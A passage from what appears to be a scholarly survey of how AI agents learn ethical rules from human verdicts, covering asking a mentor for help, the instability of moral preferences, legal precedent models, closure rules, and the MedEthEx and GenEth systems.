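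*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also have a job to do and whose actions change the situations they face later. Without help, such an agent can't reliably do well, because if one untried action leads to lasting success and another to lasting failure, it can't tell which is which until it is too late. With a mentor and local generalisation, the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of steps, and the share of steps on which it asks a question goes to zero. The paper allows infinitely many situations, whereas earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number, so an agent could eventually ask about all of them.

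Local generalisation seems more plausible for drug doses than for consent. When a patient withdraws her consent, her record may change by a single word, but the right action changes completely. Plaut and colleagues' proof requires only a representation in which similar cases have similar right answers, so distance needn't follow the wording. But somebody still has to build a detector that treats the withdrawal of consent as a big change.

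All these guarantees are relative to whoever answers the agent's questions. If the mentor presses patients too readily, an agent that does the same has zero regret.

### Do language models look for evidence against their own rule?

A solver can find questions on which the rule sets disagree, but an agent built on a language model may have to think of its own. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 experiment. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and had them propose other triples to work out what it was. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" and tests only triples like 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" every time and never learn that the guess is too narrow.

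In the new version, a language model sees a triple that fits the hidden rule and three others. On each of up to 45 turns, it states a guess, proposes a new triple and learns whether that triple fits the hidden rule. All eleven set-ups mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess, with between 1.4 and 7 of these for every one that didn't. Success rates over 80 games ranged from 6 to 73 per cent.

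Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts that help people with this task. One is an instruction to construct a triple that is opposite to the last one in some respect, and the other is an instruction to look for two complementary rules at once. They report that such prompts raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 per cent, but according to their table, those averages cover only the six set-ups in which the model reasons at length before answering. In the five set-ups where the model answered directly, the average was 19 per cent, and it rose to 25 per cent with the "opposite" prompt but fell to 13 with the two-rule prompt. The strongest model tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, so newer models may do better.

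The ratio of the two kinds of test is an imperfect measure of how well a model asks questions. When the mid-sized model Qwen3-14B was allowed to reason first, its success rate rose from 23 to 34 per cent even though it proposed far fewer triples that contradicted its guess. Jhaveri and colleagues also acknowledge that a test that fits the current guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower. For example, if the carer believes MedEthEx's principle, asking about the some-harm case is a test that fits her guess, since she expects "try again", but the answer "accept" would refute it. If she believes the most specific rule set, the same test doesn't fit her guess. The question is equally informative either way because the candidate rule sets disagree about the case.

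### Whether people give the same answer twice

These calculations assume that the ethicist never changes her mind. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how realistic that is by asking people the same moral questions on different days. Participants recruited online chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repetition harder to notice.

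The larger of the two studies analysed 52 people. They made their usual choice more than 99 per cent of the time on three easy pairs, but departed from it 12 to 14 per cent of the time on three controversial pairs. Only 5 people made the same choice every time on all six pairs. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 per cent across both studies, but the results tables show no rate above about 14 per cent. Boerstler and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8 to 20 per cent of people changed their answers to dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

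Haste doesn't seem to explain this. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair), and leaving out quick answers didn't make the rest more stable. People were least consistent when the weights implied by their other choices rated the two patients nearly equal. However, they had no stake in the decision, and doctors might be more or less consistent.

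Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73 to 75 per cent for models of two different people. When Boerstler and colleagues instead generated answers from a fixed set of rules, applied consistently, the models from different sessions still agreed only 88 per cent of the time. Many different models can fit the same sixty answers, and that alone could explain more than half of the apparent inconsistency.

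People may find an open case easy to judge. Most ethicists would probably easily say that the carer should try again when a false rumour has put a patient at risk of serious illness. But as a learner narrows down where someone draws the line, its questions move closer to that line, where the person's answers are least stable.

Wavering makes a question less valuable. Suppose the ethicist gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right, and the carer follows it. She should then ask only if

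min(pA, (1 − p)T) − e(pA + (1 − p)T) > c.

In the some-harm case, with equal weights and equally bad mistakes, a perfect answer is worth T/3. If e is 14 per cent, an answer is worth 0.19T, which is more than 40 per cent less.

### Choosing questions when answers waver

Choosing questions efficiently can make a wrong answer harder to discover. Suppose the ethicist would normally say "accept" in the some-harm case but mistakenly says "try again". Only MedEthEx's principle now fits, so the agent treats both open cases as settled and never asks about them again. If it did ask about the severe-harm case and the ethicist said "accept", no monotone rule set would fit, and the agent would know that something was wrong. But an agent that asks only about open cases never finds such a contradiction, because some rule set fits whichever answer it gets. So it should probably ask about some settled cases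 too.

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people who scored patients on 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 questions. They compared choosing questions at random with two other methods. The first asks about the pair closest to the dividing line of a single fitted model. The second keeps a probability distribution over models and chooses the question with the most informative answer.

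Both methods beat random questions as long as people's views stayed fixed. When simulated people switched to different moral weights partway through, the probabilistic method with 5 features often recovered and overtook random questions within 10 to 20 further answers. With 10 features and a switch after 20 or 30 questions, both methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they still relied on answers from before the switch.

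They also had little or no advantage when people used if-then rules but the learner assumed weighted sums. When answers were noisy only in close calls, the probabilistic method stayed ahead, but when people's underlying weights varied from one question to the next, choosing questions adaptively gave almost no benefit. Boerstler and colleagues found evidence that people waver in close calls and some evidence that their weights shift between sessions, so it isn't clear from the simulations which approach would work better for real people. Keswani and colleagues recommend finding out what kind of instability to expect before choosing questions adaptively.

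### Repeating the question, asking others and recording reasons

The simplest remedy is to ask again on another day. If each answer in the medical example is independently wrong 14 per cent of the time, an agent with equal weights that asks once about each open case it reaches ends up with the right rule set 78 per cent of the time. Asking three times and following the majority raises this to 91 per cent. The agent can skip the third question when the first two answers match, so it needs about 2.2 questions per case on average. But repetition doesn't correct a mistake that the ethicist makes every time, and it helps little with someone who changes her mind half the time.

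Asking several people can reveal a mistake that one person makes consistently, but pooling their answers may hide a real disagreement. For one pair of kidney patients, 52.9 per cent of all answers favoured the same patient, while individuals made their usual choice 86 per cent of the time. Most people had a fairly steady view, but some favoured one patient and some the other. It would be misleading to report the majority answer as what people think, and asking more people would only measure the split more precisely.

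Asking for reasons can settle more than asking for a verdict alone. Suppose the ethicist says "accept" in the some-harm case. If she explains that preventing harm is never enough unless the treatment also improves the patient's life, she has also answered the severe-harm case. If she says that this harm is too mild, she favours the middle rule set. People can give poor reasons for verdicts they reached differently, so the agent should sometimes check the explanation against the severe-harm case. Boerstler and colleagues suggest asking for explanations as future work, but don't test whether it makes answers more stable.

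### When the person is absent, hurried or not entitled to decide

The mentor in these theorems always answers. If a real mentor answers only with probability q, and asking takes the carer the same effort either way, a question is worth only q times as much. She also needs a default for when nobody answers, which raises the same problems that defaults raise for an agent that abstains. The hospital can reduce these problems by asking early. The agent can identify both open cases today, so the ethicists can discuss them at a meeting instead of over the phone at night. With forty features there may be too many open cases to list, but the agent can start with those that come up most often.

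A hurried colleague may approve whatever the agent suggests. Boerstler and colleagues cite evidence that people's answers about kidney choices are affected by feedback and by its source. So it would be sensible for the agent to describe the patient and ask for a verdict before revealing which one it favours.

The theorems also don't cover whether the mentor has the right to decide. A night nurse may be entitled to decide what happens to her patient but not to set the hospital's policy for every similar refusal. If the agent deletes every rule set that contradicts her answer, it lets her set that policy without telling anyone. It could instead follow her answer for this patient, record who gave it and why, and leave the rule sets unchanged until someone with the authority to set a precedent decides.

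## Treating an open case as undecided until someone decides it

In common law countries, earlier rulings bind later courts, so judges have long had to work out who may set a precedent and how far it reaches. When no earlier ruling settles a dispute, the judge decides it within the limits of earlier decisions, and her decision then limits later judges. She needn't suppose that the law already contained a hidden answer. An agent could treat its open cases the same way. On this view, the ethicists' judgments leave two cases in the medical example undecided, and the hospital doesn't yet have an answer for anyone to look up.

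### What an earlier decision fixes

In the introduction to *The Logic of Precedent*, Horty (2025) explains the idea with two parents, Jack and Jo, who have agreed to treat each other's decisions about their children as precedents. Emma, who is nine, has done her chores and homework but hasn't finished her dinner. Jo lets her stay up and watch television because she is nine. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks Jack for the same thing. Max has done his chores but hasn't finished his dinner or homework, and Jack refuses because he hasn't done his homework.

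If Jo had laid down a strict rule that children of nine or over may stay up, Jack would have broken it. But on what is probably the most common view among legal theorists, Jack may *distinguish* Max's case by adding an exception for unfinished homework to Jo's rule. Horty credits Joseph Raz, who drew on A. W. B. Simpson, with two limits on such changes. The new rule must be narrower than the old one, and it must still give the original result in the original case. Jack can't change the rule to "girls may stay up", because that would let a seven-year-old girl stay up, which Jo's rule didn't. He can't limit it to children who have finished their dinner either, because Emma hadn't finished hers.

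Horty's own account, the *reason model*, uses no rules. It develops a proposal from Grant Lamond's *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), which argues that later courts must treat the earlier court's weighing of the reasons in its case as correct. Jo ranked being nine above an unfinished dinner, so Jack couldn't reverse that ranking. Nobody had ranked being nine against unfinished homework, so he was free to rank those himself. Horty shows that the reason model is equivalent to the view that judges may change rules within Raz's two limits.

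### Two precedents about trade secrets

Researchers in AI and law often describe a dispute by its *factors*, which are legally relevant facts that each favour one side. Prakken notes that early programs that used factors generated debates like those between good lawyers but didn't compute a winner. Later researchers have studied which outcomes the precedents allow.

Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, use an example with six factors. A plaintiff accuses a defendant of misusing a trade secret. It helps the plaintiff if the defendant deceived him, if the defendant bribed one of his employees, or if he had taken security measures. It helps the defendant if the information is available elsewhere, if anyone could reverse-engineer the product, or if the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders. Each factor is present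 or absent, so there are 2^6 = 64 possible situations. Courts have decided two of them:

- In the *deception case*, the plaintiff had deception and security measures on his side, and the defendant had availability elsewhere and disclosure. The plaintiff won, and the judge gave deception as the reason.
- In the *disclosure case*, the plaintiff had only bribery on his side, and the defendant again had availability elsewhere and disclosure. The defendant won, and the judge gave disclosure as the reason. (One line of the article prints deception as the reason here, but that factor favours the plaintiff and was absent. The explanation below it gives disclosure.)

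A precedent *forces* an outcome in a new situation if deciding the other way would contradict it. How often this happens depends on what the court recorded. Under the *result model*, which Horty now calls the a fortiori model, the record contains only the facts and the winner. The precedent then forces the same outcome only if the new situation has all the factors that favoured the winner and no opposing factors that were absent from the precedent. Under the reason model, the new situation needs only the factors in the judge's stated reason. If s is the set of factors in the precedent, X the stated reason and x the winning side, the precedent forces a win for x in situation t when

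X ⊆ t and (factors against x in t) ⊆ (factors against x in s).

Under the result model, the deception case forces a win for the plaintiff whenever there are deception and security measures but no reverse engineering. The other three factors can be present or absent, which gives 8 situations. The disclosure case forces a win for the defendant in 4. Once the record includes the reasons, security measures no longer matter in the deception case and availability elsewhere no longer matters in the disclosure case, so both numbers double. (These counts are calculated from the two precedents.)

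| What the record contains | Plaintiff must win | Defendant must win | Either may win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and winner (result model) | 8 | 4 | 52 |
| Facts, winner and reason (reason model) | 16 | 8 | 40 |

Under the reason model, the plaintiff must win whenever there was deception and nobody could reverse-engineer the product. The defendant must win whenever the plaintiff disclosed the secret, took no security measures and was not deceived. A court can decide the remaining 40 situations either way. In one of them, an employee was bribed but anyone could reverse-engineer the product, and nobody has ranked those two factors.

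### A classifier with a third output

Liu and colleagues connect precedents with *classifiers*, functions that assign an output to each situation. Their classifiers must give each of the 64 situations one of three outputs: 1 if the plaintiff wins, 0 if the defendant wins, and "?" if either decision would be consistent. A classifier must also be monotone in both directions, so an output of 1 or 0 carries over to every situation that favours the same side at least as strongly. A "?" does not carry over in this way.

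To represent a precedent, Liu and colleagues drop any factors that favoured the winner but were not part of the stated reason. The deception case becomes a situation with deception, availability and disclosure, but no security measures, in which the plaintiff wins. Their representation theorem is that a set of precedents is consistent if and only if some classifier meets these conditions and gives every reduced precedent its actual outcome. The proof constructs such a classifier, which outputs 1 or 0 for a situation if a precedent forces that outcome, and "?" otherwise.

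A case is open, and gets a "?", exactly when the classifiers that fit the precedents disagree about it. This third output therefore summarises the whole version space without listing it. Before any court has decided anything, that space contains 7,828,354 two-way monotone classifiers, which must name a winner every time.

The classifier also supplies explanations. The plaintiff won the deception case because of two facts that are together enough to decide it: there was deception, and nobody could reverse-engineer the product. A lawyer could also explain the disclosure case by saying that the plaintiff would have won if the defendant had deceived him as well as bribing his employee. An agent can offer no such explanation for an open case, and it should say that the precedents allow either outcome.

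### Recording a reason in the medical example

The ethicists who advised MedEthEx gave verdicts, and the program received no reasons with them. Suppose that they had recorded one in case 3, the refusal of chemotherapy, where some harm and some benefit were at stake and the verdict was "try again". If the recorded reason is that harm alone suffices, the benefit drops out of the description, and the carer must also try again when there is some harm and no benefit. That settles the some-harm case. By the monotone condition it settles the severe-harm case too, so only MedEthEx's principle remains. (The figures for this example again come from calculations on the published table.)

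The ethicists couldn't have recorded that the benefit alone sufficed, because the carer would then have to try again when there is some benefit and no harm. Case 2 has that combination, and its verdict was to accept the refusal. If the ethicists had cited harm and benefit together, all three monotone rule sets would remain.

One sentence from an ethicist would therefore have decided both open cases. MedEthEx in effect decided them itself when it used case 3 to build a clause that ignores the benefit.

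A recorded reason can extend a precedent only in the direction of its own outcome. An ethicist might have said in case 3 that harm would not have been enough without the benefit. That would point towards accepting the refusal in both open cases, but a record containing only the facts, reason and winner can't include it. To record that view, the ethicists would have to judge one of the open cases. An agent could store such remarks separately, and probably should, but then it has to decide how much weight to give a comment about a hypothetical patient.

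The way a record groups the facts also affects whether a new case is open. In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, by Canavotto and Horty, Emma has folded her clothes but thrown her toys on the floor, and she has handed in her homework but been inattentive in class. Jo reasons in steps, concluding that Emma tidied her room and so behaved at home, but misbehaved at school. Jo decides that good behaviour at home matters more, so Emma can have ice cream. Then Max, who has made his bed but interrupted his teacher, asks Jack for ice cream. If the record keeps Jo's steps, Jack must say yes, because Max also behaved at home and misbehaved at school. If it keeps only the basic facts, Jack can refuse, because Jo never compared making a bed with interrupting a teacher.

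Removing the steps can also force an outcome that was open. Suppose Emma had folded her clothes, handed in her homework and been inattentive, and Jo had decided the homework made up for the inattention. Emma gets ice cream because she behaved at home, and Jo never has to weigh home against school. With the steps removed, it looks as if Jo ranked folded clothes above inattention. Jack would then have to give ice cream to an inattentive child who had folded his clothes but handed in no homework, even though Jo didn't consider that case.

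Trevor Bench-Capon objects that intermediate steps like these come from the engineers who build the models and are not part of the law. Canavotto and Horty accept that he may be right about the legal domains he discusses, but they are interested in normative reasoning more generally, and two parents can certainly agree on such steps. The medical example already depends on one, since "not fully autonomous" covers a false rumour, denial and depression. The two "try again" verdicts concerned a patient in denial and one with depression. If the record listed only those basic facts, neither verdict would apply to a patient who had heard a rumour.

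### When the precedents contradict each other

The original reason model requires consistent precedents, but real courts contradict each other, and ethicists would too. Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, studies Horty's suggestion to relax this requirement by allowing a court to make any decision that adds no *new* contradiction. A contradiction here is a pair of opposing reasons that the precedents rank both ways.

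One of her examples concerns people who have moved abroad and want to change their tax domicile. Mr A had a permanent job abroad but had spent only one month there, and he lost because his stay was so short. Mrs B was in the same position, except that she had also opened a bank account abroad, and she won because of her job. These rulings contradict each other. Mr C now applies with a job abroad and a one-month stay, but he also has a house in his home country. He must lose because the ruling against Mr A also counts against him. The ruling for Mrs B doesn't help him, because she had no house at home to weigh against her job.

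Under the general test, a court likewise may not decide for a side if some precedent opposes that decision and none supports it. Canavotto proves that at least one decision is always permitted, so the court is never obliged to decide both ways. The test is practical because the number of comparisons grows with the number of precedents, not exponentially with the number of factors.

The second ethicist contradicted case 3 by answering "accept" for severe harm and some benefit, so no monotone rule set fits all the verdicts. If we extend Canavotto's test to degrees of harm and benefit, 16 of the 18 cases still have a forced outcome, but not the same 16. The two cases now open combine some benefit with either some or severe harm, and the ethicists had judged both directly. The two that used to be open are now settled as "accept", because the second ethicist's verdict applies to them and no other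 verdict opposes it there.

That is better than having no rule set, but it's uncomfortable. If the second ethicist misread the description, his mistake now makes the carer accept every misinformed patient's refusal of treatment that would only prevent harm, however severe the harm. Canavotto's test gives every precedent its full force unless another precedent opposes it. Where the test permits both outcomes despite contradictions, she suggests comparing how many precedents support and oppose each decision. In the two newly open cases, this comparison is a tie, with one precedent on each side.

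### Building a machine's norms one decision at a time

Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) describes many courts building a shared ranking of reasons piece by piece as disputes come up. According to Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues in *Normative Reasoning for AI*, their report on a 2023 seminar, Canavotto, Horty and Eric Pacuit want machines to acquire norms this way. One possible application is a robot childminder. The Austrian research funder WWTF supports a related project to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use and explain, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

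A robot childminder might use the parents' rulings about television to decide whether Emma can watch. If Emma has again done everything except finish her dinner, Jo's ruling forces a yes. If she has done her chores but not her homework, Jack's ruling about Max forces a no. If she has done her homework but neither finished her dinner nor done her chores, no ruling settles the matter, and the robot should ask a parent. The parents never have to write a complete policy, and either of them can trace any forced answer back to the evening when one of them decided it.

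The robot shouldn't record its own guesses as precedents. A court may develop the law in an open case because it has an authority that a childminder lacks. If the robot guesses that undone chores don't matter and stores that guess beside Jo's ruling, it has made a household rule that neither parent chose.

### Gaps and closure rules

A *normative gap* is a case for which the accepted norms give no answer. Instead of waiting for a decision, a community can adopt a *closure rule*, which settles every case the other norms leave open. The best-known example is "whatever is not forbidden is permitted", and the reverse is "whatever is not permitted is forbidden".

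In the trade-secrets example, one closure rule is that the defendant wins unless the precedents force a win for the plaintiff. With the reasons recorded, the plaintiff would win in 16 situations and the defendant in 48. Under the opposite rule, the plaintiff would win in 56 and the defendant in 8. Both rules keep all the decisions consistent, but in 40 of the 64 situations the winner depends on which rule is used.

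Closure rules about permission are harder to apply when someone has to act. In the some-harm case, no judgment forbids the carer to try again or to accept the refusal. If whatever is not forbidden is permitted, she may do either. Under the stricter rule, that whatever is not permitted is forbidden, she may do neither, even though she must do one or the other. The stricter rule suits the hospital with forty safeguards better, because it can forbid sharing a record and still leave the hospital the option of withholding it.

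The precedent view involves a different permission. When the precedents leave a dispute open, the *judge* may decide for either side, but this doesn't permit the plaintiff and defendant to behave as they like. Similarly, an open case may let the ethics committee choose a policy without letting each carer act on her mood.

A closure rule also gives an answer even if nobody has considered the case, so an agent should label that answer as a default. Suppose the hospital's default is to accept refusals, a carer applies it in the severe-harm case, and the agent stores the result as a precedent. The monotone condition then requires "accept" in the some-harm case too, so both open cases count as decided although nobody has judged either.

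### Whether an open case has a right answer

Horty lists several ways to justify Jack's exception to Jo's rule, and they differ on whether an answer already existed. Jack may think the exception captures what Jo had in mind, in which case there was an answer and he could have asked her for it. He may think it is what she would have said if she had considered a child like Max. Aristotle similarly held that a judge should fill gaps in the law as the legislator would have done if he had been present. Or Jack may think the exception improves the household's rules, in which case he is adding something new.

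We can't tell which of these is true from the fact that a case is open, which means only that the judgments so far, together with the restriction on the rules, don't determine a verdict. The ethicists might all agree about the patient who refuses the injection but not have said so because nobody asked.

The difference matters for an agent that weighs rule sets by probability. If there is no right answer yet, giving "try again" a probability of 1/3 can't mean that it has a one in three chance of being right. At best, it is a forecast of what the ethicists would decide. If the agent asked them, their answer would create the policy instead of revealing it. An agent that acts only in settled cases is less affected, since the verdicts in those cases follow from earlier decisions whether or not the open cases have answers.

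A court with the proper authority makes law by ruling, even if the ruling is unwise. An ethics committee has less power. If it decides to accept the refusal in the severe-harm case, it sets hospital policy, but it may still wrong the patients who fall seriously ill because of a rumour. It's hard to believe that this case had no right answer until the committee met. The some-harm case is more plausibly undecided until then. If the treatment would only prevent a week of mild illness, thoughtful people could defend either choice, and it may matter more that the hospital treats similar patients alike than which choice it makes.

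### Early decisions and unconstrained cases

Two doctors who disagree about the two open cases can produce any of the three policies without changing their views, depending on which case arrives first and who decides it. Suppose they take turns, and one would always try again while the other would always accept. If the some-harm case comes first and the doctor who would try again decides it, her decision settles both cases and the hospital ends up with MedEthEx's principle. If the severe-harm case comes first and the doctor who would accept decides it, his decision also settles both, and the hospital ends up with the most specific rule set. In the other two arrangements, each doctor decides one case and the hospital ends up with the middle rule set.

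Horty defends precedent as one sensible way to combine many people's values into shared priorities, but he doesn't claim that it finds the best policy. For the two open medical cases, it would clearly be better for the ethicists to meet in advance. But with thousands of open cases, precedent has the advantage that whoever decides a case has a particular patient to think about.

Some courts can also *overrule* an earlier decision, which lets them correct a bad start but can unsettle many cases at once. If the hospital withdrew the verdict on the man whose religion forbids the antibiotic, the number of consistent monotone rule sets would rise from 3 to 39, and the number of settled cases would fall from 16 to 9. An agent that might have to overrule a decision needs to keep every decision on file, with its author and reason, because it can't work out which rule sets a withdrawn verdict had eliminated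 from a list of the surviving ones.

Precedents can also constrain too little. Even with reasons recorded, 40 of the 64 trade-secret situations are open, and some of them look easy. If the defendant bribed an employee and has nothing in his favour, neither precedent forces a win for the plaintiff, because neither judge ranked bribery above anything. We could add the assumption that a side with at least one factor in its favour and none against it must win. That would settle six more and leave 34 open.

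Judges may welcome this freedom because it lets them respond to circumstances that earlier courts didn't foresee, but it is less welcome in an agent that has no authority to use it. A robot childminder with only a few rulings on file would have to ask the parents about most requests. They might soon tell it to use its own judgment, and the robot would then be making the choices that the record of precedents was meant to leave to the parents.

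## When none of the candidate rule sets is right

A parent or an ethics committee can decide an open case, but only if the agent recognises that it is open. When every candidate rule set gives the same verdict, the agent treats the case as settled and has no reason to consult anyone, which is safe only if the right rule set is among the candidates.

The right rule set can be missing from the candidates for three reasons. The case descriptions may leave out something that matters, the permitted rules may be too simple to combine what the descriptions do include, or the verdicts may contradict each other. A program can detect contradictory verdicts on its own because its search then finds no rule set, but a missing feature or an overly simple kind of rule produces no such warning.

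### A missing feature

In a constructed case, a woman with a contagious infection refuses antibiotics. She understands her illness and nobody is pressuring her. The infection is fairly mild for her, but it could kill her newborn grandson, who lives with her. Her carer should surely ask her again.

Under all three monotone rule sets that fit the ethicists' verdicts, the carer accepts her refusal. Her description says only that the refusal is fully autonomous and that the treatment would prevent some harm to her and bring her some benefit. The verdict on the man who refused the antibiotic settled every case of that kind. (The figures for the medical example are again calculated from the published table.)

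More verdicts on patients who aren't contagious wouldn't reveal the problem, because the existing rule sets would perfectly fit even a thousand correct ones. Any measure of disagreement stays at zero here. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) proves this for its own estimate of the uncertainty about which model is right, which is zero if all the models make identical predictions.

Suppose an ethicist does judge the woman's case and answers "try again". No monotone rule set fits both this verdict and the one on the man with the antibiotic, so the version space is empty and the agent can detect that something is wrong. Without the monotone condition, 8,192 of the 16,384 functions still fit, so the learner would carry on. Its carers would then try again with every patient who has the same description, contagious or not. A strict assumption about the rules therefore makes a missing feature easier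 to detect, as long as someone judges a case in which the feature matters.

### Rules that are too simple

No weighted sum of harm, benefit and autonomy fits all four of the ethicists' verdicts on the original scoring scale. But suppose they had judged only cases 1, 2 and 4. With weights α for harm, β for benefit and γ for autonomy, those verdicts require

3γ > 4α + 4β, γ > β and 2β > γ.

Many weights satisfy this, such as 0.2, 1 and 1.9. If no weight is negative, they all give the same verdicts in all 18 cases, which are to try again only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and a large benefit is at stake. After three verdicts, the learner would have no open cases and 100 per cent coverage.

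It would also be wrong about case 3, where it would have the carer accept the cancer patient's refusal of chemotherapy. It would make the same mistake with a similar patient at risk of severe harm. A monotone learner with the same three verdicts would still have six rule sets and four open cases, including case 3. So the learner with the unsuitable rules looks more certain than the monotone learner, whose rules are better, and it will never ask about the cancer patient if it asks only about open cases.

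### Verdicts that no rule set fits

Once the ethicists judge case 3, no weighted sum fits all their judgments. The program can report that the version space is empty, but it can't work out the cause from that alone. Here the rules were too simple, and in the contagious patient's case a feature was missing. In other cases, an ethicist may have misread a description.

Some learners discard verdicts that conflict with the rule they choose, which leaves open whether any of the candidate rule sets is right. Wang, Li and Bao (2024), in *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts*, point out that ILED, the program behind Dyoub and colleagues' chatbot, fails when its examples are inconsistent. In their example, a chatbot receives two suggestions about a young person in debt who is thinking of self-harm, one to encourage him and the other to restrain him. Their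 program scores each candidate rule by the number of examples it covers minus the number that conflict with it, keeps the highest-scoring rule, and ignores the conflicting examples.

That is reasonable if the minority verdict is a mistake. But if the hospital has judged ten ordinary patients and one contagious one, such a program would discard the verdict on the contagious patient. Any learner that tolerates a few wrong verdicts can lose the evidence of a missing feature in the same way.

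### How GenEth resolves contradictions

GenEth, built by two of MedEthEx's designers, instead prompts the user to explain the contradiction. Its principles are lists of minimums, like MedEthEx's, but it starts with no duties or scales and adds them as an ethicist enters cases.

MedEthEx starts from a judged case and lowers its minimums, whereas GenEth starts with minimums so low that every action counts as preferable to every other, then raises them. Suppose an action can score −1, 0 or 1 on a single duty, so the difference between two actions runs from −2 to 2. The difference is 2 in the judged case and −2 in the reversed case, which the principle must exclude. Raising the minimum from −2 to −1 excludes it. If the principle must also not rank an action above an equal one, the minimum has to rise to 1.

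If raising the minimums excludes a case that the principle should cover, GenEth starts a second list for it. Anderson and Anderson (2014) show this in *GenEth* with a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should leave him alone. A minimum of −1 for respecting his autonomy is enough to get this right. In the second, he drifts in and out of his lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. Covering both cases requires two lists, so an action is preferable if it does better at staying in lane, or if it does at least as well on both lane-keeping and autonomy.

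After six cases, the principle also has the car take over from a speeding driver unless taking over could harm someone, for example by delaying a trip to hospital. This rule came from a case of driving far over the limit, but the learned minimum score is only 1. The car would therefore also take over for mild speeding if it were given the score that Anderson and Anderson gave to speeding on the way to hospital.

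An earlier example, from Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH*, shows the dialogue about contradictions most clearly. A system reminds patients to take their medicine and must decide whether to notify an overseer when they don't. In the first case, the patient will come to harm without the medicine, so the system should notify the overseer. In the second, the medicine would make the patient slightly more comfortable, but he doesn't want it, so the system should not.

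So far, the only feature recorded for the second case is benefit, which favours notifying. GenEth requires the preferred action to do better on at least one duty. A wider scale for benefit can't meet that requirement, so GenEth prompts the ethicist for another feature, and the ethicist supplies respect for autonomy. This check exposes a missing feature without needing two conflicting verdicts.

In the third case, the medicine would bring a considerable benefit, such as ending debilitating symptoms, but the patient again doesn't want it. The system should notify. At this point benefit is recorded only as present or absent, so the second and third cases have identical descriptions but opposite verdicts. GenEth prompts the user to change a verdict, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or widen the scale of an existing feature. The ethicist widens the benefit scale to run from −2 to 2.

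In the next case, a patient could get a small benefit but doesn't respond to the reminder. The system should notify the overseer, who needs to know that the patient isn't responding. This contradicts the second case, so the ethicist adds a new duty, to maximise interaction. The final principle is to notify the overseer if doing so prevents harm, responds to a lack of interaction, or secures a considerable benefit.

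GenEth found the contradiction, but the ethicist had to think of the feature that removed it, and another ethicist might have chosen a different repair. She could have said that a silent patient hasn't refused anything, so notifying doesn't go against his autonomy, which also removes the contradiction. But the interaction duty requires the system to notify even if a silent patient would get no benefit from the medicine, and the other repair doesn't. Both repairs fit all the verdicts, so consistency can't show which is right.

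Wang and colleagues say that earlier ethics programs of this type, including GenEth, don't consider conflicts during learning. That seems unfair to GenEth, which prompts users for cases that might contradict earlier ones and for cases involving combinations of duties that the principle doesn't yet cover. But it needs someone to enter the conflicting case, and it can't identify a duty that nobody has mentioned.

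Anderson and Anderson later tested GenEth's principles by asking five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains. Their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 instances, or 88 per cent, and no question had a majority against the program. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 instances, or 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions came from the training cases, so the test showed more about whether other ethicists accepted the original verdicts than about whether the principles generalised. Disagreement was most common in MedEthEx's domain.

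Anderson and Anderson think agreement could improve if the questions reflected the relevant features more directly. It probably would, but the rewording might also remove details that would lead an ethicist to notice a missing feature.

### Measuring how well the best candidate fits

An agent can also check whether even its best hypothesis explains the evidence well. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this with a robot arm that learns how to carry a cup from people who guide it by hand. The robot's hypotheses involve three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A hypothesis θ gives each feature a weight, and the robot assumes that a person chooses a movement x with probability

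P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β θ·Φ(x)),

where Φ(x) lists the movement's costs on the three features and β is how closely the person follows the hypothesis. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with θ, which they restrict to a fixed length so that values of β are comparable. If β is low under every hypothesis, none of them explains the movement much better than chance.

Twelve people showed the robot how to move the cup. When they tried to keep it away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right hypothesis. When they instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, a preference that none of the hypotheses included, the robot's confidence was low throughout. But from a different starting position, some movements that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and these made the robot confident that the person wanted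 to keep the cup away from the laptop.

The test also raised false alarms. When asked to keep the cup near the table, people lowered it gradually, but the best movement under the robot's formula was straight down. A single demonstration therefore looked poorly explained even though the feature was on the list. Combining all twelve demonstrations led the robot to the right hypothesis.

In another study, 12 people physically corrected the robot as it worked. When a correction concerned something outside the robot's hypotheses, estimating β significantly reduced the final error compared with fixing it (p = 0.001). Otherwise the two methods performed about the same. The error fell because the robot largely ignored corrections that none of its hypotheses explained, so it avoided learning something false but didn't learn what the person wanted. It would be dangerous for a hospital's agent to ignore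 the verdict on the contagious patient just because no candidate rule set explained it. Bobu and colleagues also describe a better option for such settings, stopping to ask for clarification when every hypothesis fits badly.

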